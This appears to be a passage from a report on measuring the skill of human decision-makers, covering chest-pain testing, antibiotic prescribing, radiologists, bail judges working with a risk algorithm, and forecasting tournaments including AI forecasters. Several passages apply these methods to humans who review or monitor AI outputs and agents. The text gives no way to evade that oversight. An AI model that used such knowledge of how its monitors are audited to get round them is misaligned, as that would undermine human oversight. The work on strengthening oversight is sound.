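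A doctor who tests chest pain too readily may be misjudging the risk, or may judge it correctly but especially dread missing a heart attack in a patient with the textbook symptom. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when such explanations can be told apart. They never can be without further assumptions, because any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs if the decision maker's priorities may vary with every characteristic of the case, or if the unseen outcomes may take any value.

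The second difficulty is that the records don't show whether untested patients had blockages. Suppose doctors test 60 of 100 similar patients and find 12 blockages. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40 could have had one. If none did, the doctors knew exactly whom not to test, and no analysis of these records could rule that out.

Suppose another team is randomly assigned 100 patients of the same kind, tests 90 of them and finds 20 blockages. Ignoring sampling error, at least 20 in every 100 such patients have a blockage, so the first team must have missed at least 8 among its 40 untested patients, or 20%. If the first team also tested patients of some other kind and found blockages in only 5% of them, it ranked the two groups in the wrong order and should have moved some tests from the second group to the first.

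Even this proves that the team predicted wrongly only if it cares equally about a blockage in either group. Rambachan's test therefore requires the analyst to assume that certain characteristics affect the team's beliefs about risk but not its priorities. The analyst also needs a way to limit what the unseen outcomes could be. The test then compares people who are alike in every characteristic that might affect priorities, and looks for groups that the team ranked in the wrong order of risk.

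Rambachan applied it to the 25 New York judges who had decided the most cases about releasing defendants before trial. At least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear in court, even allowing for priorities that varied with a defendant's race and age. The judges responded too little to differences in risk, and they made their largest errors on the defendants with the lowest and highest risk. In simulations, letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases did at least as well as these judges under every set of priorities tried. Letting it decide all their cases did worse than the judges under some of those priorities.

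Mullainathan and Obermeyer close the gap with different assumptions. To find under-testing, they assume that

- doctors would want to test any group with an event rate above 2%, and would not knowingly leave it untested;
- patients without an ECG or troponin test were not people whom doctors had recognised as high-risk but unfit for treatment;
- triage teams received comparable patients and affected their later health only through testing.

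Only the comparison between shifts depends on the third assumption, so a reader who rejects it must still explain the 30-day events. The claim about chest pain also depends on the assumption that doctors dread missing a heart attack equally, whatever the patient's symptom.

### Antibiotics in Denmark

Selective labels are not a problem when the outcome is observed whatever the doctor decides. *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023) studies such a case, using 36,972 first consultations for suspected urinary tract infections at 175 Danish clinics. The doctor sends a urine sample to a hospital laboratory, which takes about three days to report whether it contains bacteria. Because waiting can be painful and risky, the doctor decides whether to prescribe an antibiotic before the result comes back. The laboratory reports on both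 treated and untreated patients, so an analyst can calculate hit and false-alarm rates directly.

Doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 39% of consultations, close to the share of samples with bacteria, so the totals don't show that they often treated the wrong patients. Figures in an earlier version of the study, by Ribers and Ullrich (2020), imply that about four in ten prescriptions went to people without a bacterial infection. If 39% of samples contained bacteria, the doctors had a hit rate of about 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 25%.

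Not every mismatch is a mistake, because the quick tests available in a clinic are unreliable and a doctor may reasonably treat a patient who turns out to have no infection. Ribers and Ullrich used a statistical model to separate each clinic's diagnostic skill from the weight it gave to antibiotic resistance, and found that clinics differed widely in both. A computer-based prescribing rule would have reduced unnecessary prescriptions by about 23%, partly by predicting infections better and partly by imposing priorities that the doctors did not share.

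Some selection remains even here, because the results describe errors only among patients whose urine a doctor sent for analysis. Doctors may not send a sample when a case seems obvious.

### Choosing which decisions to examine

The heart-attack study suggests a rule for checking people who oversee AI systems. An algorithm may choose which of their decisions to examine, but those decisions must be judged against an independent outcome. A hospital that had counted every disagreement with its model as a mistake would have blamed its doctors for missing thousands of heart attacks that probably never happened. A bank could use a second model to pick out payments that a reviewer approved but that look fraudulent, and should then find out whether they were. Even the AI being overseen could choose which decisions to examine, because having a decision selected does not count against the reviewer.

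The outcomes should also cover a group of similar decisions, because one bad result after a reasonable approval may be bad luck, just as it may be when one low-risk patient does badly after being sent home. An algorithm can select cases only by the warning signs in its data, so the selected cases will miss some kinds of error and make others seem more common than they are. To learn how often an overseer is right overall, an organisation also needs a random sample of decisions.

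Selective labels make an AI overseer's false alarms much harder to detect from records of outcomes than missed errors. If the overseer approves an action, its consequences may eventually show whether that was a mistake, but nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. To measure false alarms, the organisation would have to find out, for instance by running some blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system.

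## Radiologists and bail judges who receive comparable cases

An analyst can compare two emergency teams that see the same kind of patient, even without knowing what was wrong with the patients they didn't test. Economists have compared individual radiologists and judges in the same way. The method works where cases reach people by rota, or by who happens to be on duty, so that everyone receives the same mix. If one person then flags or misses more cases than a colleague, the difference comes from the person rather than the cases. Researchers call such assignment quasi-random because it involves no lottery but works about as well as one.

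### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. There were more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, Chan and Gentzkow's research institute at Stanford. The researchers could see how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia. They could also see many of the missed cases, because a patient sent home with pneumonia tends to come back and be diagnosed soon afterwards. They could not see the false alarms, because a healthy patient who takes antibiotics looks much like a sick patient cured by them.

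The study found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. If they had differed only in their threshold, those who diagnosed more would have missed less.

In this invented example, radiologists A and B each read the X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 5.

| | Diagnosed | Rightly | Wrongly | Missed | Cost |
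|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 135 | 90 | 45 | 10 | 95 |
| B | 165 | 75 | 90 | 25 | 215 |
| A, diagnosing as many as B | 165 | 94 | 71 | 6 | 101 |
| B, diagnosing as few as A | 135 | 69 | 66 | 31 | 221 |

The hospital sees only how many patients each radiologist diagnosed and how many sick patients each missed. B diagnosed 30 more patients than A and missed 15 more. Both had the same number of sick patients, so B must have caught 15 fewer. B's 30 extra diagnoses must therefore include 45 more false alarms than A's, to make up for the 15 fewer correct ones. The hospital can calculate this difference without knowing how many patients were sick, but it can't calculate either radiologist's false-alarm rate.

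A looser threshold would reduce A's misses from 10 to 6, as the third row shows. B's extra misses therefore point to lower sensitivity, with a d′ of about 2.0 compared with 2.9 for A.

B's habit of diagnosing more is nevertheless a sensible response to seeing less clearly. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, then by the formula for β given earlier, a radiologist should diagnose when the evidence is at least 9 × 1/5 = 1.8 times as likely to come from a sick patient as from a healthy one. Both radiologists do almost exactly that, but B diagnoses more patients because B can rule out pneumonia less often. Real radiologists seem to behave in the same way. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of the study, they consider missing a case of pneumonia worse than treating a healthy patient, and this leads the less skilled among them to diagnose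 more people.

That is why a common rule can do harm. Suppose the hospital notices that B diagnoses 22% more pneumonia than A and orders B to come down to A's number. B's false alarms fall from 90 to 66, but misses rise from 25 to 31, and the total cost goes up slightly. Training B to A's level of skill would cut the cost by more than half. (The third and fourth rows assume the normal curves behind d′.)

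SIEPR reports that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Skill explained less of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia, where thresholds matter more. These shares come from a statistical model of how radiologists set their thresholds, so they are less certain than the finding that radiologists differ in skill.

### Bail judges who can overrule an algorithm

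*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges who, unlike the radiologists, were overseeing a machine. The judges work in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States and decide whether arrested people go home or stay in jail until their trial. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommends jail for the riskiest 16% of defendants. The judge may overrule it for any reason. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

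By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence before the case ends. But a lenient judge and a strict one may both overrule the algorithm often while agreeing with it about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more or fewer of them, performs as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

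The 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores include some whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released (the problem of selective labels). The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes because quasi-random assignment gave the judges comparable cases. For each cut-off on the risk score, they took the defendants below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off were released. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far. Without the comparison between judges, the records would show only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

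With it, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Misconduct averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. The later journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same percentages of judges.

Part of the evidence needs no extrapolation. High-risk defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct at a rate 14.8 percentage points higher than lower-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. For judges to have reduced misconduct by jailing other lower-risk defendants instead of these high-risk ones, those they jailed would have had to be even more likely to commit misconduct.

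Another estimate is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random. Random release would produce the misconduct rate of all defendants, which the researchers put at 14.7%, while the rate among those the judges released was 15.9%. This result is much less secure. Judges released 83% of defendants, so the two rates together imply that only about 9% of those in jail would have committed misconduct, which would mean that judges tended to jail the lower-risk defendants. The uncertainty in the 14.7% alone gives that 9% a standard error of about 6 points, and the standard error of the 69% is 14 points. Most of these judges could still be choosing somewhat better than chance.

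### What the better judges do differently

The results for single judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%. The researchers instead labelled judges low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and labelled the rest high-skill. The high-skill group therefore contains judges who may well do worse than the algorithm. Overall, though, misconduct was 1.5 points lower under the high-skill group than it would have been under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher under the low-skill group.

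Low-skill judges did not overrule the algorithm more often than high-skill ones. Experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not distinguish the two groups either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight traits, and chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* similarly reports that, among 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI's help, years of experience, specialising in the chest and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. An organisation that wants to know which of its overseers improve on a machine's decisions will have to measure their performance.

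The low-skill and high-skill judges gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm uses. Angelova and colleagues used those facts to model each group's decisions, much as Goldberg had modelled the clinical psychologists. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. The high-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that they knew something valid that it lacked. Some of this contrast arises because the judges were sorted by their results, but luck does not explain all of it, since judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise).

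The additional information came mostly from the report that each judge read before the hearing. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely than high-skill judges to release people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the low-skill ones gave more weight to race, and the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford to pay.

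The study also measured how judges' decisions changed after they heard a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, so a change in decisions is evidence of bias. Low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the fall reaching about 12 points in the second shift. High-skill judges' release rate did not change detectably, but the standard error was 2.2 points for each group, so the difference between the groups could still be due to chance. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably fall as a result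 of the stricter decisions.

### How far to trust the comparison

Comparing decision-makers' performance is fair only if their cases are comparable. If a hospital sent its hardest X-rays to its best radiologists, they would look worse than they are. The same would happen to a company's best reviewers if they received its most doubtful AI outputs. The bail court runs day and night, with full-time judges on weekdays and others covering nights and weekends, and people arrested at night may differ from those arrested at noon. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared judges within the same kind of shift and period. In these comparisons, the defendants each judge saw were similar in every recorded characteristic. Unrecorded differences could remain, but it is hard to see who would have steered particular cases to particular judges.

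Judges might also care about something other than the outcome in the data. A judge who worries only about violence could look unskilled because many of the people they release miss court dates. The researchers repeated the analysis with violent offences only, and with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges also didn't seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to be fairer too. The measure still has a weakness, because an arrest depends on the police as well as on the defendant.

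Judges may also want to protect themselves. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice presumably has less to fear if the release goes wrong. Where judges are protecting themselves, teaching them to predict better will not change their decisions much.

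Another problem is that judges also set the conditions of release. High-skill judges ordered supervision about 13 percentage points more often than low-skill ones, and drug or alcohol treatment about 9 points more often, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from ordering them rather than from better predicting who is dangerous. They would still be better judges, but an algorithm that only ranks people by risk couldn't reproduce that part of their advantage.

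Each judge decided only about 610 cases on average, of which about 500 ended in release. For a judge with that many releases and a misconduct rate near 16%, the standard error from chance alone is 1.6 points, which is large compared with the average gap of 2.4 points. For a judge with 100 cases, the minimum for inclusion, it is about 4 points. The researchers allowed for this by pulling noisy results towards the average when they estimated the shares of 90% and 10%, so those shares are usable, but a court could not fairly discipline an individual judge on these figures.

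### Corrections

The most direct remedy is to stop judges from overruling the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. It would also lose what the best judges add. A court could restrict only the low-skill judges, but it would first need enough cases to identify them. The researchers also suggest building the facts that high-skill judges use into the algorithm.

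Pressure to follow algorithmic advice more closely seems to achieve little. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing re-election. The judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

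The evidence for providing better information is stronger and comes from a randomised trial. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo followed 4,752 referrals to child-protection services in Northampton County over 14 months. Some supervisors' case files came with an algorithmic risk score, which the supervisors were free to ignore. When they had the score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The result is for supervisors as a group, so it doesn't show which of them used the score well.

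Training aims to improve skill itself. Currie and Macleod (2018) find that doctors whose decisions respond more to a patient's condition achieve better health outcomes. In their model, better diagnosis benefits all patients and spares some an intensive procedure they do not need. Angelova and colleagues propose, but did not test, teaching judges which additional facts matter and giving them regular feedback about people they released who later committed misconduct. In the laboratory experiments on feedback that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people learned little from outcomes alone, which favours teaching over outcome feedback alone.

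An organisation can also change who handles which cases without changing anyone's skill. *Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for child-protection investigators in Michigan, who receive cases in rotation and recommend whether a child should go into foster care. As with the two radiologists, the rotation reveals how much better one investigator is than another at a given kind of case, even though nobody can observe what would have happened to the removed children had they stayed at home. The simulation divided cases into high-risk and low-risk and let investigators trade one kind for the other, at rates that steered each investigator towards the kind they handled relatively well.

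In the simulation, unnecessary foster placements fell by up to 14%, and missed maltreatment also fell. No investigator received a workload they would like less than their old one. That condition matters because high-risk cases are usually harder and more distressing, and the service already struggles to keep its staff. A simpler scheme, which fixed only the number of cases per person and ignored investigators' preferences, reduced errors further but made 27% of investigators worse off by at least a tenth.

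## Forecasting tournaments and what separates good forecasters

The answer to a question about world events becomes known regardless of what anyone predicted, so forecasting avoids the selective labels problem that complicates the study of doctors and bail judges. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

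The questions had deadlines and definite answers, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They could revise their forecasts until a question closed, on average after 102 days. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), the project had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions over the whole tournament, and its forecasts were more accurate than those of professional analysts with access to classified information.

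The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared information and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

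Midway through the second year's questions, average error was 8% lower for trained individuals than for untrained individuals, 18% lower for untrained teams, 28% lower for trained teams and 51% lower for superforecasters. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over all four years, a large gain for less than an hour of training. The results for training and teams are trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned. Superforecasters were selected for their performance, so their lead reflects both their own ability and the effect of working together.

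### The Brier score

The measure of error was the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. (Mellers and colleagues also add the squared error for "no", which doubles every score but leaves the percentages above unchanged.)

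The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. An organisation could score reviewers of AI outputs the same way if it asked them how likely each output was to be faulty and later found out which ones were.

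To see why a forecaster scores badly, the analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

= (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number in group k, fₖ is the probability stated in that group, oₖ is the share of those events that happened, and o is the share of all events that happened. The calibration term measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, so zero is best. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Variability depends only on the questions.

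Take an invented forecaster who answers 100 questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 50 × 0² = 0 | 50 × 0.20² = 2.00 |
| 50% | 20 | 7 (35%) | 20 × 0.15² = 0.45 | 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 |
| 90% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 30 × 0.30² = 2.70 | 30 × 0.30² = 2.70 |
| All | 100 | 30 (30%) | 3.15 | 4.75 |

Dividing the totals by 100 gives a calibration term of 0.0315 and a resolution of 0.0475. Variability is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.0315 − 0.0475 + 0.21 = 0.194. This forecaster is badly overconfident at 90%. Someone who answered 30% to every question would have perfect calibration but no resolution, and would score 0.21, which is worse. So good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Resolution is like sensitivity in signal detection, because improving it requires telling cases apart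 better.

The project's forecasters were fairly well calibrated overall, but less so when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute these errors to forecasters' failure to update their forecasts. Training, teams and selection improved both calibration and resolution, and much of the superforecasters' lead came from better resolution.

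### Skill or luck

In any large group, some people will have an excellent year by luck. If their success was all luck, their next year should be average. More generally, if scores in two years correlate at r, someone who was 2 standard deviations better than average in the first year should be about 2r standard deviations better in the second, or 1.2 if r is 0.6. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

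*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that superforecasters' scores did not regress toward the average in their second year, a result that occurred two years in a row. Skill alone can't easily explain this, because any score that depends partly on luck should regress a little. Working in elite teams probably improved their forecasts enough to offset the regression. Superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. The project could have separated these effects by randomly assigning half of its top performers to work alone.

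Scores from a wider group are better evidence of lasting skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". An organisation can check its reviewers the same way by comparing their results in one half of their cases with those in the other half, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges.

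### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed the BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to find out how each treatment improved the forecasts. They illustrate its three components with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%.

- Information: a forecaster who sees the first toss answers 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. The answers still average 25%, and they vary with the outcome.
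- Bias: a forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 60% or 0%. The average is 30%, which is too high.
- Noise: a forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one. The answers are again 50% or 0%, but they vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome.

In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of everything relevant to it, is above zero. The forecaster perceives a distorted version, Z. Both follow normal curves, and Z* has a variance of 1. Then

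bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

In the BIN model, a forecaster who is unaware of any bias or noise reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. To use the model, an analyst needs only forecasts and outcomes for many questions, and doesn't have to know which cues a judge used, which the lens model requires.

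Satopää and colleagues applied it to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Their estimates imply that untrained individuals gave such changes an average probability of about 38%. The table shows how much each treatment reduced the Brier score through each component, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score.

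| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams, without training | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams, with training | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

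Noise reduction was the largest effect in every row. Removing all noise would cut the error of a typical comparison group by about half. Removing all bias would cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying perfect information. In the last two rows, the three effects add up to less than the actual improvement, so the model doesn't fully explain why teams and superforecasters did better.

The project designed the training to correct biases, so it is surprising that the training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. This is partly because the model estimates only one bias for each group, its average lean towards or away from change. Overconfidence and personal biases that differ between forecasters therefore count as noise. Training may have corrected some of these personal biases, so the result does not show that organisations can ignore their reviewers' personal biases.

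Teams did reduce bias in the model's sense. Satopää and colleagues suggest this was because the project had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to look for opposing arguments. A team that only shares its opinions might not do as well.

Shortly before a question closed, superforecasters began to give too little probability to late surprises. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the leader boards encouraged this bias. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better score in the 95% of cases where it doesn't happen. The penalty in the other 5% makes their average score worse, but underreporting may still improve their chance of finishing first. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if people want the best expected score, so an organisation that gives a prize to its top-ranked reviewer could undo the benefit of using such a rule.

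### Correcting forecasts after people have made them

An analyst can also correct forecasts without changing the forecasters, most simply by recalibrating each person's forecasts. If events the invented forecaster puts at 90% happen 60% of the time, and those at 50% happen 35% of the time, the analyst can replace the stated probabilities with those frequencies. The calibration term then falls to zero, and the Brier score falls from 0.194 to 0.1625, a 16% improvement. Resolution stays the same, because relabelling the forecasts doesn't make them any better at separating events that happen from events that don't.

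That estimate of the improvement is optimistic because the analyst used the same questions to find the error and to test the correction. The figure of 60% comes from 30 events and has a standard error of 9 percentage points. It would be safer to move the forecasts only part of the way and test the new numbers on later questions. The analyst should also recheck the numbers regularly, because a forecaster who learns about the overconfidence may correct it, and the software would then correct it again.

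Another correction gives more weight to forecasters with better records. If one person says 60% and another says 90%, a simple average is 75%. Giving the second person three times the weight raises the average to 82.5%. The weights should stay nearly equal while records are short, since a few lucky answers can make an average forecaster look excellent. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm gave forecasters different weights, discounted older forecasts and then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%.

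Forecasters call this last step extremizing. A common formula for it is

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then reads a different, independent report that justifies raising the forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%. But someone who had read both reports would multiply the two sets of odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, and arrive at 84%. The formula gives the same answer with a = 2. If both people had read the same report, 70% would already be right and a should be 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) analyses this dependence on how widely information is spread among the forecasters, using superforecasters' predictions from the tournament. In practice, an analyst can choose a by trying different values on questions with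 known answers.

The same reasoning applies to several reviewers who each inspect a different part of an AI agent's work. If each finds a separate reason for suspicion, their combined suspicion should be greater than the average.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Extremizing, which moves the average forecast further from 50%, can make a shared error worse. If the average is 30% when the forecast should be 60%, squaring the odds moves it to about 16%.

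### Questions that resolve late or never

None of these scores is available for a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Reciprocal scoring tries to fill the gap. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The score is the squared distance between the prediction and that median, so the organiser can calculate it at once. If the members of the other group are capable and think hard about the question, their median should be close to the truth, and the best way to predict it is to think hard about the question too. (The "truth serum" methods that psychologists and economists have devised also reward people without a known answer.)

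Reciprocal scoring fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, but a shared misconception leads both groups to a median of 2%. A forecaster who answers 2% gets a perfect score of 0, while one who sees the mistake and answers 20% gets a worse score of 0.18² = 0.0324. The dissenter can score better only by giving an answer they believe is wrong. Scoring reviewers by their agreement with an AI has the same flaw. Choosing groups with different training and assumptions reduces this risk in reciprocal scoring but doesn't remove it.

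An organisation could instead trust the long-term forecasts of people with good short-term records. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons made forecasts on 172 questions, offers a test of this approach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions resolved by then was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks. An organisation therefore could not have used these short-term records to choose between the pessimists and the optimists.

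### Forecasts of AI progress

The same tournament shows that good forecasters can be badly wrong in the same way. Participants forecast AI scores on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). They also forecast when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad; one did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

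| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Extremizing would have made the error worse. With a = 2, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad becomes about 0.06%. They would probably still have scored well under reciprocal scoring against other superforecasters.

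These four outcomes reflect a single trend, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. They also don't show that the experts were better at forecasting technology in general. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology too, and their forecasts there were less accurate. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may have expected faster change in all technologies, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on green technology.

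Superforecasters may have had the opposite problem of expecting too little change. That habit worked well in the IARPA tournament, where the status quo held about 81% of the time, but badly for AI benchmarks in these years. A reviewer who has learned how often one AI system fails could make the same mistake by expecting a new version to fail just as often.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the extended trend. This resembles Meehl's findings about clinicians, and it gives organisations an easy test, since a human forecast should at least be more accurate than an extended trend line.

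### AI forecasters and people in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the two main live comparisons. One is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could not statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The institute had earlier extrapolated, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that this would happen in November 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, though the difference could be due to chance.

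Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. This is a serious objection because teamwork and updating improved accuracy in the IARPA tournament. The institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment for the old baseline becomes less reliable over time.

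Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on an old baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the following scores for the bots.

| Season | Score of the bot team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
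| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The latest gap is less than 1% and could easily be due to chance. The four most accurate individuals were still human. Adding bots with poor records made the average worse. A team of the ten top-ranked bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

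A good score does not show where an AI's accuracy comes from. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI that copies a market repeats the market's errors, so people checking it need to know how accurate it is when there is no price to copy.

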